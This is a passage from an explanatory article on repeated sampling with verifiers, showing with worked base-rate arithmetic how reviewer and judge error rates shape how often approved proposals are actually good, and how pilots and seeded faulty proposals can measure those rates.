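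Under this rule, samples drawn for a problem after the verifier has accepted a candidate are wasted. In simulations based on the CodeContests data, moving the unused budget to unresolved problems and updating the plan after each rejection scored an average of 0.56 points higher than the fixed plan.

The pilot has to resemble the real workload. When Iyengar used small groups of the oldest SWE-bench agents to predict the coverage of later ones, every forecasting method greatly underestimated it, because the later agents were much stronger. A new generator can change the verifier's error rates, so it needs a new pilot. If the pilot's labels come from weak tests, the plan will be tuned to pass those tests, which wrong solutions can also pass.

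### When a person or a model approves proposals

The same arithmetic applies when a person, or a model acting for one, approves one of several proposals. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, and reads them one at a time until approving one. If half of the proposals are good, the approved one is good 90% of the time. If only 5% are good, the reviewer reads about seven on average, and the approved one is good only 32% of the time. Asking a weak source for proposals until one passes can therefore lead to a worse decision than the reviewer's record on ordinary proposals suggests.

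A second check helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If only 5% of proposals are good and a model judge with the same error rates as the reviewer screens them first, 81% of approved proposals are good, provided the two make errors independently. If the reviewer instead approves everything the judge passes, the figure stays at 32%.

The measured error rates do not carry over to human reviewers in the same way. Iyengar's rates come from unit tests, reward models and model judges, and people may be stricter, more lenient or more easily tired. People can also ask questions and compare proposals, which the simple formula leaves out. The maintainers in METR's study approved 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. That figure is a rough estimate of how often they accept good work, but not of how often they accept bad work. An organisation can measure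 how often its reviewers accept bad work by adding proposals with known faults to the review queue and counting how many are approved.
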